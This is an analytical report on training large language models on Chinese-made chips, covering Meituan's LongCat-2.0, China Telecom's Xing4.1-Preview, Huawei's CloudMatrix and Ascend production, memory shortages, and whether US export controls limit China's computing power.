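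Zeng and colleagues also record sudden jumps in the model's error, which they call loss spikes. Short spikes did little harm, but long ones could push benchmark results close to random guessing and upset the balance of work among the model's experts. When a spike appeared, the software skipped that update and returned the data to a later batch. If the spike persisted, it also made the updates smaller. Ant attributes the spikes mainly to particular combinations of data and training state, and names faulty machines as another cause. Spikes can therefore occur on uniform clusters too. The divergence after moving between platforms, by contrast, clearly comes from using different hardware.

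The run produced a model, which Ant released. It scored about as well as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek's V2.5, but Ant acknowledged that it was behind V3. Ant compared versions trained on devices A and D. They scored 82.3 and 82.5 percent respectively on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and correctly answered ten and eight of 30 competition mathematics questions. These differences are too small to suggest that the weaker chip harmed the model.

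The mixed-cluster experiments by Chinese state laboratories and telecom operators have not produced a comparable model. They measured only speed and short stretches of learning. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has since built FlagOS, a software system that supports 35 chips from 21 makers. FlagOS can adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day. This makes it easier to move a model between clusters, as Ant did, but doesn't merge the clusters into one.

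### LongCat-2.0 and the price of using 50,000 chips

On 30 June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far to be trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. Less than two weeks earlier, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, had said that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips.

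Meituan reports in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens with "no rollbacks", meaning engineers never had to return to an earlier saved version. At the launch, Meituan also claimed a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

These figures are consistent. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, and Meituan says the run lasted a little over a month. By the six-operations rule, the run took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's training. This is one of the few runs for which a Chinese company has published enough to estimate how well a large domestic cluster worked.

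Training on a trillion tokens a day required about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second from Meituan's cluster, or 67 trillion from each of its 50,000 chips. That is about a fifth of what DeepSeek got from each H800. The cluster did the work of about 8,300 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, so Meituan needed roughly six chips to match each H100.

If the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, slower arithmetic explains only a small part of the gap. The 910C has a peak speed of about 750 trillion operations per second, roughly three quarters of an H200's, according to AI Frontiers. Meituan would then have used only about 9 percent of its cluster's peak. The true share may be higher, because the six-operations rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and because Meituan described its speed as "more than" a trillion tokens. The 910C also combines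 two dies in one package, so if Meituan counted each die as a chip, the estimate doubles to 18 percent, still only about half of what DeepSeek achieved.

Meituan compensated by using more chips, and completed 10²⁵ operations in about a month, which is a large run for any company. Utilisation was low, so a second run on the same cluster could be much faster.

The identity of Meituan's chips is less certain than many accounts suggest. Its model card mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of task). xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* points out that the popular figure of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs combines press reports with outsiders' guesses from details such as memory size, and disputes that Meituan ever published the number. But The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes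 the 50,000 to a company statement, and the trade publication 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) quotes a figure of more than 50,000 from Meituan's introduction to the model.

数智前线 also reports, from its own sources, that the chips were Huawei Ascends. The DoNews account supports this, saying that Meituan's engineers improved how their system handles faults in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. A cluster of another maker's chips would have no obvious reason to use HCCL. It is therefore fairly certain that Huawei made the chips, but the exact model is less certain.

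Meituan had worked on Chinese chips since 2023. Its engineers rewrote many basic operations that Nvidia's customers get ready-made, partly to improve numerical accuracy, and built versions that give exactly the same answer every time. This makes faults easier to find, because any difference between two runs is then an error. They also reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent. In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software-engineering tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Self-reported scores warrant some caution, but the model evidently works, since a preview version was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models.

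### Xing4.1-Preview and what the engineers had to change

China Telecom's account of its own run gives fewer totals but is more useful to engineers. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pretraining a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The lab used Huawei's MindSpore framework, so neither the chips nor the framework came from an American company. China Telecom formally launched the model as Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December 2026, according to *中电信Xing4.1-Preview* (谭, 2026).

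China Telecom's engineers designed the model around the chip's weaknesses. The 910C multiplies matrices quickly, but its memory bandwidth and its speed at other arithmetic are more limited. A model with many narrow layers spends more time on the operations that these limits slow down. The engineers therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10 percent for a model of similar size.

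They also removed pipeline parallelism, which in their example left chips idle 27 percent of the time. Instead, each chip stores a slice of the parameters and collects the rest of a layer from neighbouring chips just before it needs them. This creates heavy traffic, which is practical only because Huawei groups the chips into "SuperPoDs" with very fast internal links. Only gradient averaging requires traffic between SuperPoDs. Fast links, which the American limits no longer count, can therefore make up for some of a chip's other weaknesses.

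On a test cluster of 1,024 accelerators, the engineers measured how long one training step took as they changed the software:

| Change | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline | 36.4 |
| Parameters divided within each SuperPoD, no pipeline | 31.8 |
| The same, with one chip computing each correction that several had duplicated | 28.9 |
| The previous setup, with less repeated arithmetic | 26.9 |
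| The 28.9-second setup, with some gradients computed earlier to free memory | 24.5 |

The last setup ran almost 50 percent faster than the first on the same chips, so an estimate of a cluster's power based only on chip counts can go out of date within months. However, the baseline was a plain pipeline, and a better pipeline schedule alone reduced the time to 34.2 seconds.

The servers' ordinary processors sometimes delayed the AI chips by running background tasks. Keeping those tasks away from the training software raised speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips but by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192, because a larger cluster has more machines that might be late. A mixed cluster would have this problem in addition to those caused by mixing chips, so the experiments on about a thousand mixed chips probably understate what would be lost on ten thousand.

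These measurements do not give a utilisation figure for the pretraining run. The test processed 16 passages at a time, each 262,144 tokens long, whereas ordinary pretraining mostly uses much shorter passages. At 24.5 seconds per step, the six-operations rule gives only about 17 trillion useful operations per second for each accelerator. This undercounts the work done, because the rule leaves out attention and the selection of earlier tokens for it, which together took nearly two thirds of the computing time in one sampled layer.

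The finished model, Xing4.1-Preview, tied for third place in AI agent tasks, with 96.2 points, and came third in coding on the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). On the agent tasks, it nearly matched the leaders, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's "Flash" models, which are the lighter versions in their ranges. This makes it competitive in its class, a more modest achievement than matching the best models anywhere. China Telecom is already training models with more than a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

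### Other runs on Chinese chips

The speech-technology company iFlytek trained Spark V3.5, a model with over 100 billion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend chips two years before LongCat-2.0. 数智前线 describes it as the first model of that size trained on a domestic cluster. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at its peak more than a thousand engineers worked at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei. Few customers could expect that much help, so iFlytek's success did not mean that an ordinary Chinese developer could do the same. By June 2026 iFlytek had put most of a planned cluster of 30,000 Ascend cards into service.

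Baidu switched on a cluster of 34,000 of its own Kunlun chips in April 2025 and has trained ERNIE 5.1 on Kunlun hardware, according to the same account. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has confirmed pretraining its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. Neither report includes a training time or a token count, and a large cluster may spend much of its time on other work.

Smaller projects have used less common chips. Moore Threads and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained RoboBrain 2.5, a robot model with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,000 Moore Threads chips. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon. Each has a peak of 196 trillion operations per second, so the cluster's peak speed equalled that of about 44 H100s. These projects show that the chips and software can complete a training run,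 but models of this size demand much less of the network than a frontier language model does. 数智前线 notes that robot models have become a testing ground for Chinese chips because they are small and need little data.

In a Shenzhen project, a team from Huawei and three research institutes used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to a Shenzhen government social-media post reported by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The team adjusted all the parameters, which requires much more memory and communication than adjusting a few. But the model had already acquired most of its knowledge during pretraining elsewhere, and DeepSeek was not among the institutions credited in the post.

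A developer can also pretrain on one make of chip and use another for post-training or inference. Moving work to Chinese chips frees Nvidia chips for pretraining, and Chinese companies already routinely run inference on Chinese chips.

### Failed runs and the labs that kept Nvidia

DeepSeek is the most important counterexample. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. 数智前线, citing other press reports, writes that DeepSeek also trained V4 on Nvidia chips in 2026, and suggests that the company put speed and model quality ahead of changing its hardware.

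DeepSeek may now be trying again to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a story from STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, which cited several industry sources. The story describes only a plan, so it is not yet evidence that the chips are adequate. A finished V5 trained on Ascend would be stronger evidence than most of the runs in the table, because DeepSeek has experience with both makes of chip and has already rejected Ascend once.

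Other companies have bought Chinese chips without training on them. A large internet company that buys chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, told 数智前线 that it used them only for inference. 云鹏 (2026) writes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that many Chinese teams have adapted models to run on domestic chips, but very few have trained a flagship model of more than 100 billion parameters entirely on domestic chips and software.

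When the Chinese AI company MiniMax presented its M4 model in December 2026, its founder Yan Junjie gave the model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to Chi and Xu. Yan also said that redesigning the system had made the model 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. His statement is some evidence that good software and the freedom to buy weaker chips had not given MiniMax as much computing power as it wanted. Founders of AI companies everywhere want more chips, and Yan did not blame export controls in the remarks that the Global Times printed, but a state-run newspaper has little reason to exaggerate a Chinese company's shortage.

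Companies announce successful runs and rarely mention unsuccessful ones, so the public record makes training on Chinese chips look more reliable than it is. The R2 story became known only because people spoke to a newspaper.

### What company statements leave out

Nearly all the figures in the table come from companies describing their own work, and most of those companies have a commercial or political reason to emphasise Chinese hardware. 量子位 complains that outsiders usually learn only that such a run succeeded and a few test scores. China Telecom disclosed more than most by livestreaming the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days in November. The broadcast is decent evidence that the cluster exists and works, but it could not show how the company carried out the rest of the training.

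The most important figure missing from these reports is utilisation. Meituan announced that it had raised utilisation "1.5倍", which can mean to either 1.5 or 2.5 times the earlier level, and DoNews gives no starting figure. Chi and Xu write that China Telecom increased training speed by 15 to 30 percent, but they give no baseline either. Readers can't convert such gains into the number of H100s that each cluster could replace.

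Even the number of chips is ambiguous. China Telecom refers to 8,192 "cards", while Huawei's announcement, in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), calls them "NPUs", its term for AI processors. Huawei's software can treat the two dies in a 910C as separate processors. If the companies counted dies, the cluster had 4,096 complete chips and half the peak speed of a cluster with 8,192.

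A chip is usually called "domestic" if a Chinese company designed it. Some Ascend chips contain dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through shell companies, and their memory may come from stockpiles of foreign HBM. A successful training run on such chips shows that Huawei's design and software are good enough, but not that Chinese factories can supply another 50,000 chips.

Statements about the final training run also leave out the preparation. Developers run many small experiments before they choose a design, and may train on text generated by other models. In 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments on its R1 model, which it trained on H800s. A company could similarly experiment on Nvidia chips, do the final run on Ascends, and describe the model as trained on domestic hardware. It would have even more reason not to mention the Nvidia chips if they were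 smuggled.

Finally, Chinese-made chips can exceed the American export limits. The 910C has about three quarters of the H200's speed and a TPP of roughly 12,000, two and a half times the limit of 4,800. LongCat-2.0 (if its chips were 910Cs) and Xing4.1-Preview are therefore evidence that Chinese developers can train large models on fast domestic chips, which the limits don't restrict. Whether 50,000 chips just under the limit would do as well remains untested. Ling-Plus comes closest to a test, since two of the five kinds of device used to train it were slow enough to fall under the limit, but Ant has not published how much of the training they did.

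## What many weaker chips cost, and whether China has enough of them

A developer that replaces a few fast chips with many slower ones has to pay for the extra chips and for the additional networking, electricity, repairs and engineers they require. Outsiders can estimate some of these costs because Huawei sells a system designed around this trade-off. For Chinese companies in 2026, getting enough chips is harder than covering these costs.

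### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 newer chips in a single rack. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as one of those chips, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. The power figures come from Tom's Hardware, and a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second:

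| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits, petaflops | about 300 | about 180 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 |
| Kilowatts per petaflop | 1.86 | 0.81 |

Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same peak speed. Patel and colleagues put the figure at 2.5, which would follow if Nvidia's system drew about 136 kilowatts. The difference is smaller for memory, at 1.9 times the power per unit of bandwidth and 1.2 times per unit of capacity, so Huawei's system compares better in inference than in training.

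Nvidia can connect 72 chips with copper cables because they all sit in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and copper doesn't work well over that distance. Huawei therefore uses optical fibre, which needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. CloudMatrix has 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, and each one draws power and can fail. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. Unlike Nvidia, Huawei could not wait for a faster chip instead.

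Customers have still bought many of these systems, which Huawei calls supernodes. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, their combined peak speed equals that of about 290,000 H100s.

### Larger systems and their networks

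Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link up to 8,192 chips. Tao (2026) reports in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that the version Huawei showed in public in summer 2026 had 1,024 chips, with a combined 8-bit peak of 1,000 petaflops. At the same speed per chip, the full system would match the peak of about 4,100 H100s. A successor with 15,488 chips is due in late 2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei has since moved its chip plans forward by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit speed of one coming chip, the Ascend 960PR. All of these speeds are announced peaks, not measurements from training runs.

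A network for 8,192 chips also works differently from one for 72 or 384. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, explains the difference in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). In the NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384, all the chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they are sending to. Huawei can't build that for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested.

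Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second for each chip in each direction, slightly more than the NVL72's 0.9. That is how fast a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach its destination much more slowly. Huawei doesn't publish how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other per second, which would settle the matter.

The SuperPoD's design suits some work better than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores fewer of them. The messages between experts are then very small, so a chip's link speed matters less than how quickly it can send one message after another. Software that keeps most of the heavy traffic between neighbouring chips could therefore get good performance out of the SuperPoD. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive, but finds too little evidence from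 working systems to conclude that it makes up for the weaker chips.

### Costs that grow with the cluster

Tao recounts that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With the same failure rate per chip, a run on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour. If restarting and redoing lost work took ten minutes each time, the smaller cluster would lose 5 percent of its time and the larger one 17 percent. Engineers can reduce this loss by saving the model more often and replacing faulty machines faster. But a developer with three times as many chips has to cut the time lost per stop to about a third to lose the same share of time overall.

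Optical links add to the problem. Fifty thousand 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems would have about 900,000 optical transceivers. If only 1 percent failed in a year, technicians would have to replace about 25 a day.

The Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per useful operation as the Nvidia system when both run at the same utilisation, and the gap widens if the Huawei system's utilisation is lower. If the Nvidia system runs at 40 percent of its peak and the Huawei system at 30 percent, the ratio rises to 3.1. With the Nvidia system still at 40 percent and the Huawei system at 18 percent, the ratio would be about 5. The 18 percent figure is the more favourable estimate for Meituan's run, if its chips were 910Cs.

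The cost of engineers' time is harder to estimate. Epoch AI judges that CANN, Huawei's software for the Ascend, is still years behind Nvidia's, so customers have to write and debug more themselves, as Meituan did. Much of this extra work comes from inexperience and shrinks with each run. Huawei has published most of CANN's code so that customers can improve it, and Chinese labs that are short of chips have a strong reason to do so.

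The chips themselves are probably the largest cost. Analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, the chip's peak speed divided by the H100's, which is nearly the same as dividing their TPPs. The next table combines Epoch AI's prices for the B300 (Nvidia's current high-end chip) and the Ascend 950DT with the roughly $16 billion that Chinese companies agreed to pay for 1.3 million H20s:

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
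|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | about $40,000 | 2.5 | $16,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about $20,000 (assumed) | 0.5 | $40,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | about $12,300 | 0.15 | $82,000 |

A buyer limited to the H20 therefore paid about five times as much per unit of peak speed as a buyer of the B300 does. This ratio is the clearest measure of the extra cost that the 2023 thresholds imposed on training. It overstates the extra cost for inference, because H20 buyers were also paying for fast memory. The 950DT costs two and a half times as much as the B300 per unit of peak speed, but provides about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

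### What cheap electricity can and cannot replace

Electricity in mainland China averaged $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022, and by 2025 the price had fallen to $56 in some regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a CloudMatrix owner pays as much for electricity per unit of peak speed as an NVL72 owner does at about $130.

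Electricity is in any case a small part of the total cost. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment in operation there draws 170 megawatts and that the site has cost $6.4 billion. Running that equipment all year at $56 per megawatt-hour would cost about $83 million, or 1.3 percent of the capital cost. Over four years, electricity would add about 5 percent to the capital cost, not counting cooling.

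The supply of electricity matters more than its price. Patel and colleagues point out that American developers often can't get enough power for a new site, whereas China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the whole American grid. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that building power stations could help China narrow the gap with the US. Abundant power lets Huawei accept an inefficient design that an American company might have to reject.

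But more electricity only helps a developer that has chips to run, and it doesn't increase the supply of chips. All the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 2.2 gigawatts if each used as much power as an Ascend in CloudMatrix.

### How many chips Huawei can make

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's output at about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI gives the same total for 2025, but its forecasts rely partly on wafer estimates from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel's figures, so the two sources are not fully independent.

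For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. It reached this number by tracing each type of chip to the memory that Huawei could obtain for it:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
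| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output will therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent across Epoch AI's ranges. Council on Foreign Relations analysts also estimated 4 percent for 2026, even though they generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

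The stockpile of foreign HBM explains much of Huawei's recent output. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the American ban took full effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would then be enough for 280,000 chips, allowing for the one package in five that fails. HBM smuggled during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

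Some memory also reached China through the exemption for packaged HBM. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that suppliers attached the memory to a cheap processor, and that Chinese companies could melt the solder and remove it. They later reported that this trade seemed to have stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result "highly speculative".

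### Dies, memory and yield

In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute make a more alarming projection, that China will be able to print "millions of high-end logic dies" in 2026. They base this on China's supply of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers. China can't buy the most advanced kind, but it bought about 90 older "immersion" machines from the Dutch company ASML in 2024 alone. Each can make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer a year. A wafer of 7-nanometre chips needs more than 80 lithography steps, and Chinese factories have to repeat the most delicate ones two to four times. They conclude that the 90 machines could still process several million such wafers, even if many dies turned out faulty.

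Their figure is an upper limit that assumes the machines run without a break and print nothing else, but Huawei needs only a small part of it. Suppose a wafer holds 66 dies, each the size of an A100's, and only one in five works, the worst yield they report for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies would then take about 120,000 wafers. That is a sixth of what SMIC could process in a year at the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026.

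However, the 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips. The target also includes dies that Huawei already has in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies. The American Enterprise Institute's projection covers only one stage of production, so it is compatible with the lower estimates of computing power. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and packaging as the other bottlenecks, but they don't estimate how many chips either would allow.

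Memory has been the tighter limit. SMIC's factories were on course in 2025 to make dies for about 1.5 million Ascends, but Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 (including some with dies from TSMC) because it lacked HBM. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, but expected 250,000 to 300,000 without foreign memory.

That forecast now looks too low because half of Huawei's output in 2026 is the 950PR, which is designed to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues were close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 for chips with Chinese HBM. The 950PR shows how a chipmaker can design around a shortage of one component, but it has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. It is meant for reading long prompts and is a poor substitute in other work.

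Low yield and slow production also limit Huawei's output. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished product, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC. At that pace, extra wafers started in the summer don't become finished chips until the following year.

Over the next few years, the limit on Huawei's output may shift from memory to the chips themselves. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, CXMT's expansion should reduce the memory gap to 11 times, but faster Nvidia chips would widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times. Huawei's total output of computing power would then be around 1 percent of Nvidia's.

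The 1 percent figure excludes chips with conventional memory, which China can probably make without foreign help. Including one such chip, the 950PR, would raise Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese components to about 2 percent of Nvidia's. The gap stays large even under assumptions that favor Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

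### How much computing power China has in total

Huawei is only one source. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made and rented, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
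| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come mainly from sales data and company reports. The other two come from simulations that draw thousands of random combinations of values from ranges the analyst considers plausible, so they depend heavily on those ranges. After news of one scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

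Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, so the true number is unlikely to be much below the bottom of that range.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which works backwards from the computing power that China's AI companies seem to need for training and for serving users. It was also 2.8 million. The agreement is partly luck, since ChinaTalk acknowledges a good deal of guesswork in its article.

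Chip counts overstate China's computing power. Huawei's Chinese competitors have shipped about 1.2 million AI chips by ChinaTalk's count, but these have only as much computing power as about 200,000 H100s.

About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents are inside China. That is 9 percent of a world total of about 20 million, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* derives from customs records and Chinese production. By the same count, 72 percent are in the United States, about seven times China's share. AI Frontiers estimated the ratio at between 9 and 12 to one. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that the United States will own more than 20 times as much computing power as China in 2026. King's ratio is higher partly because King counts what each country owns, and American companies own many chips abroad.

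China's share also depends on the date of the count, because it can fall quickly even while China's own stock grows. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the world total in ChinaTalk's count, and most of it will not go to China.

King estimates that chips rented abroad could add more than 60 percent to China's computing power, and the increase would be about 56 percent by ChinaTalk's figures. ChinaTalk seems mistaken to cite the delay in sending data over long distances as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs. The chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and that traffic is no slower if the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad, which one reader raised in reply, are a more likely obstacle. American law has also restricted such rentals since November 2026.

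National totals are a poor guide to the size of a single cluster. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with about 113,000 working Ascends, has the peak speed of about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) bases this figure on measurements of cooling equipment in satellite images and an estimate of which chips Huawei had available. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's peak speed.

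If one developer had the whole Horinger site and reached 20 percent utilisation, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the size of LongCat-2.0's, in about 72 days. China therefore has enough chips for a single run much larger than any its companies have reported. It has far fewer for a leading developer's other work, such as testing many designs and serving hundreds of millions of users. The Chinese company Moonshot paused new subscriptions when it neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

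Chinese buyers also have to share a limited supply of new chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026)). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the 160,000 chips would match about 81,000 H100s.

### Does quantity replace quality, or do the controls make quantity scarce?

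Critics of the thresholds argue that Chinese engineers will use more chips. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* predicted in 2025 that the controls would not delay China, because its engineers would learn to combine larger numbers of weaker devices, as they had done with supercomputers. The same year, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Meituan's run on 50,000 chips and CloudMatrix both support the technical part of this argument, that Chinese engineers can combine many weaker chips.

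Defenders of the controls answer that China can't get enough of the weaker chips. Patel and colleagues admire Huawei's engineering but conclude that export controls "have been effective in constraining" China's chip production. The supply figures support this view. If larger numbers of weaker chips could adequately replace stronger ones at a tolerable price, Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, which puts their suppliers at risk of prosecution, or to rent perhaps a million more abroad.

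But most of the scarcity comes from controls on HBM and manufacturing equipment, not from the limits on individual chips. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s under those limits, until a separate licence requirement ended the supply. The chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to meet the limits in force since 2022 provide about 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the computing power in China. A800s and H800s account for more than a third of that amount.

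The thresholds keep out the chips that offer the most computing power for the money, which makes the scarcity of Chinese chips matter much more. The limits on finished chips and the limits on HBM and chipmaking equipment therefore depend on each other. Huawei could have made millions more Ascends if HBM and equipment had not been restricted, and a ban on the H100 would then have been much less of a handicap. If finished chips had not been restricted, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's, and Huawei's lack of memory would hardly have mattered to them.

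### What the lag in Chinese models can show

If the controls work, Chinese models should be worse than they would have been without them. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributes this lag to weaknesses in chip manufacturing. Epoch AI, however, puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. Any effect of the controls on China's models has therefore been much smaller than their effect on its computing power.

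The gap between the top American and Chinese models has nearly disappeared by one measure. The website *US vs China* quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which puts it at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but that doesn't prove they failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. The scores may also understate the gap, because they bunch together when a test becomes easy for every leading model, and American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

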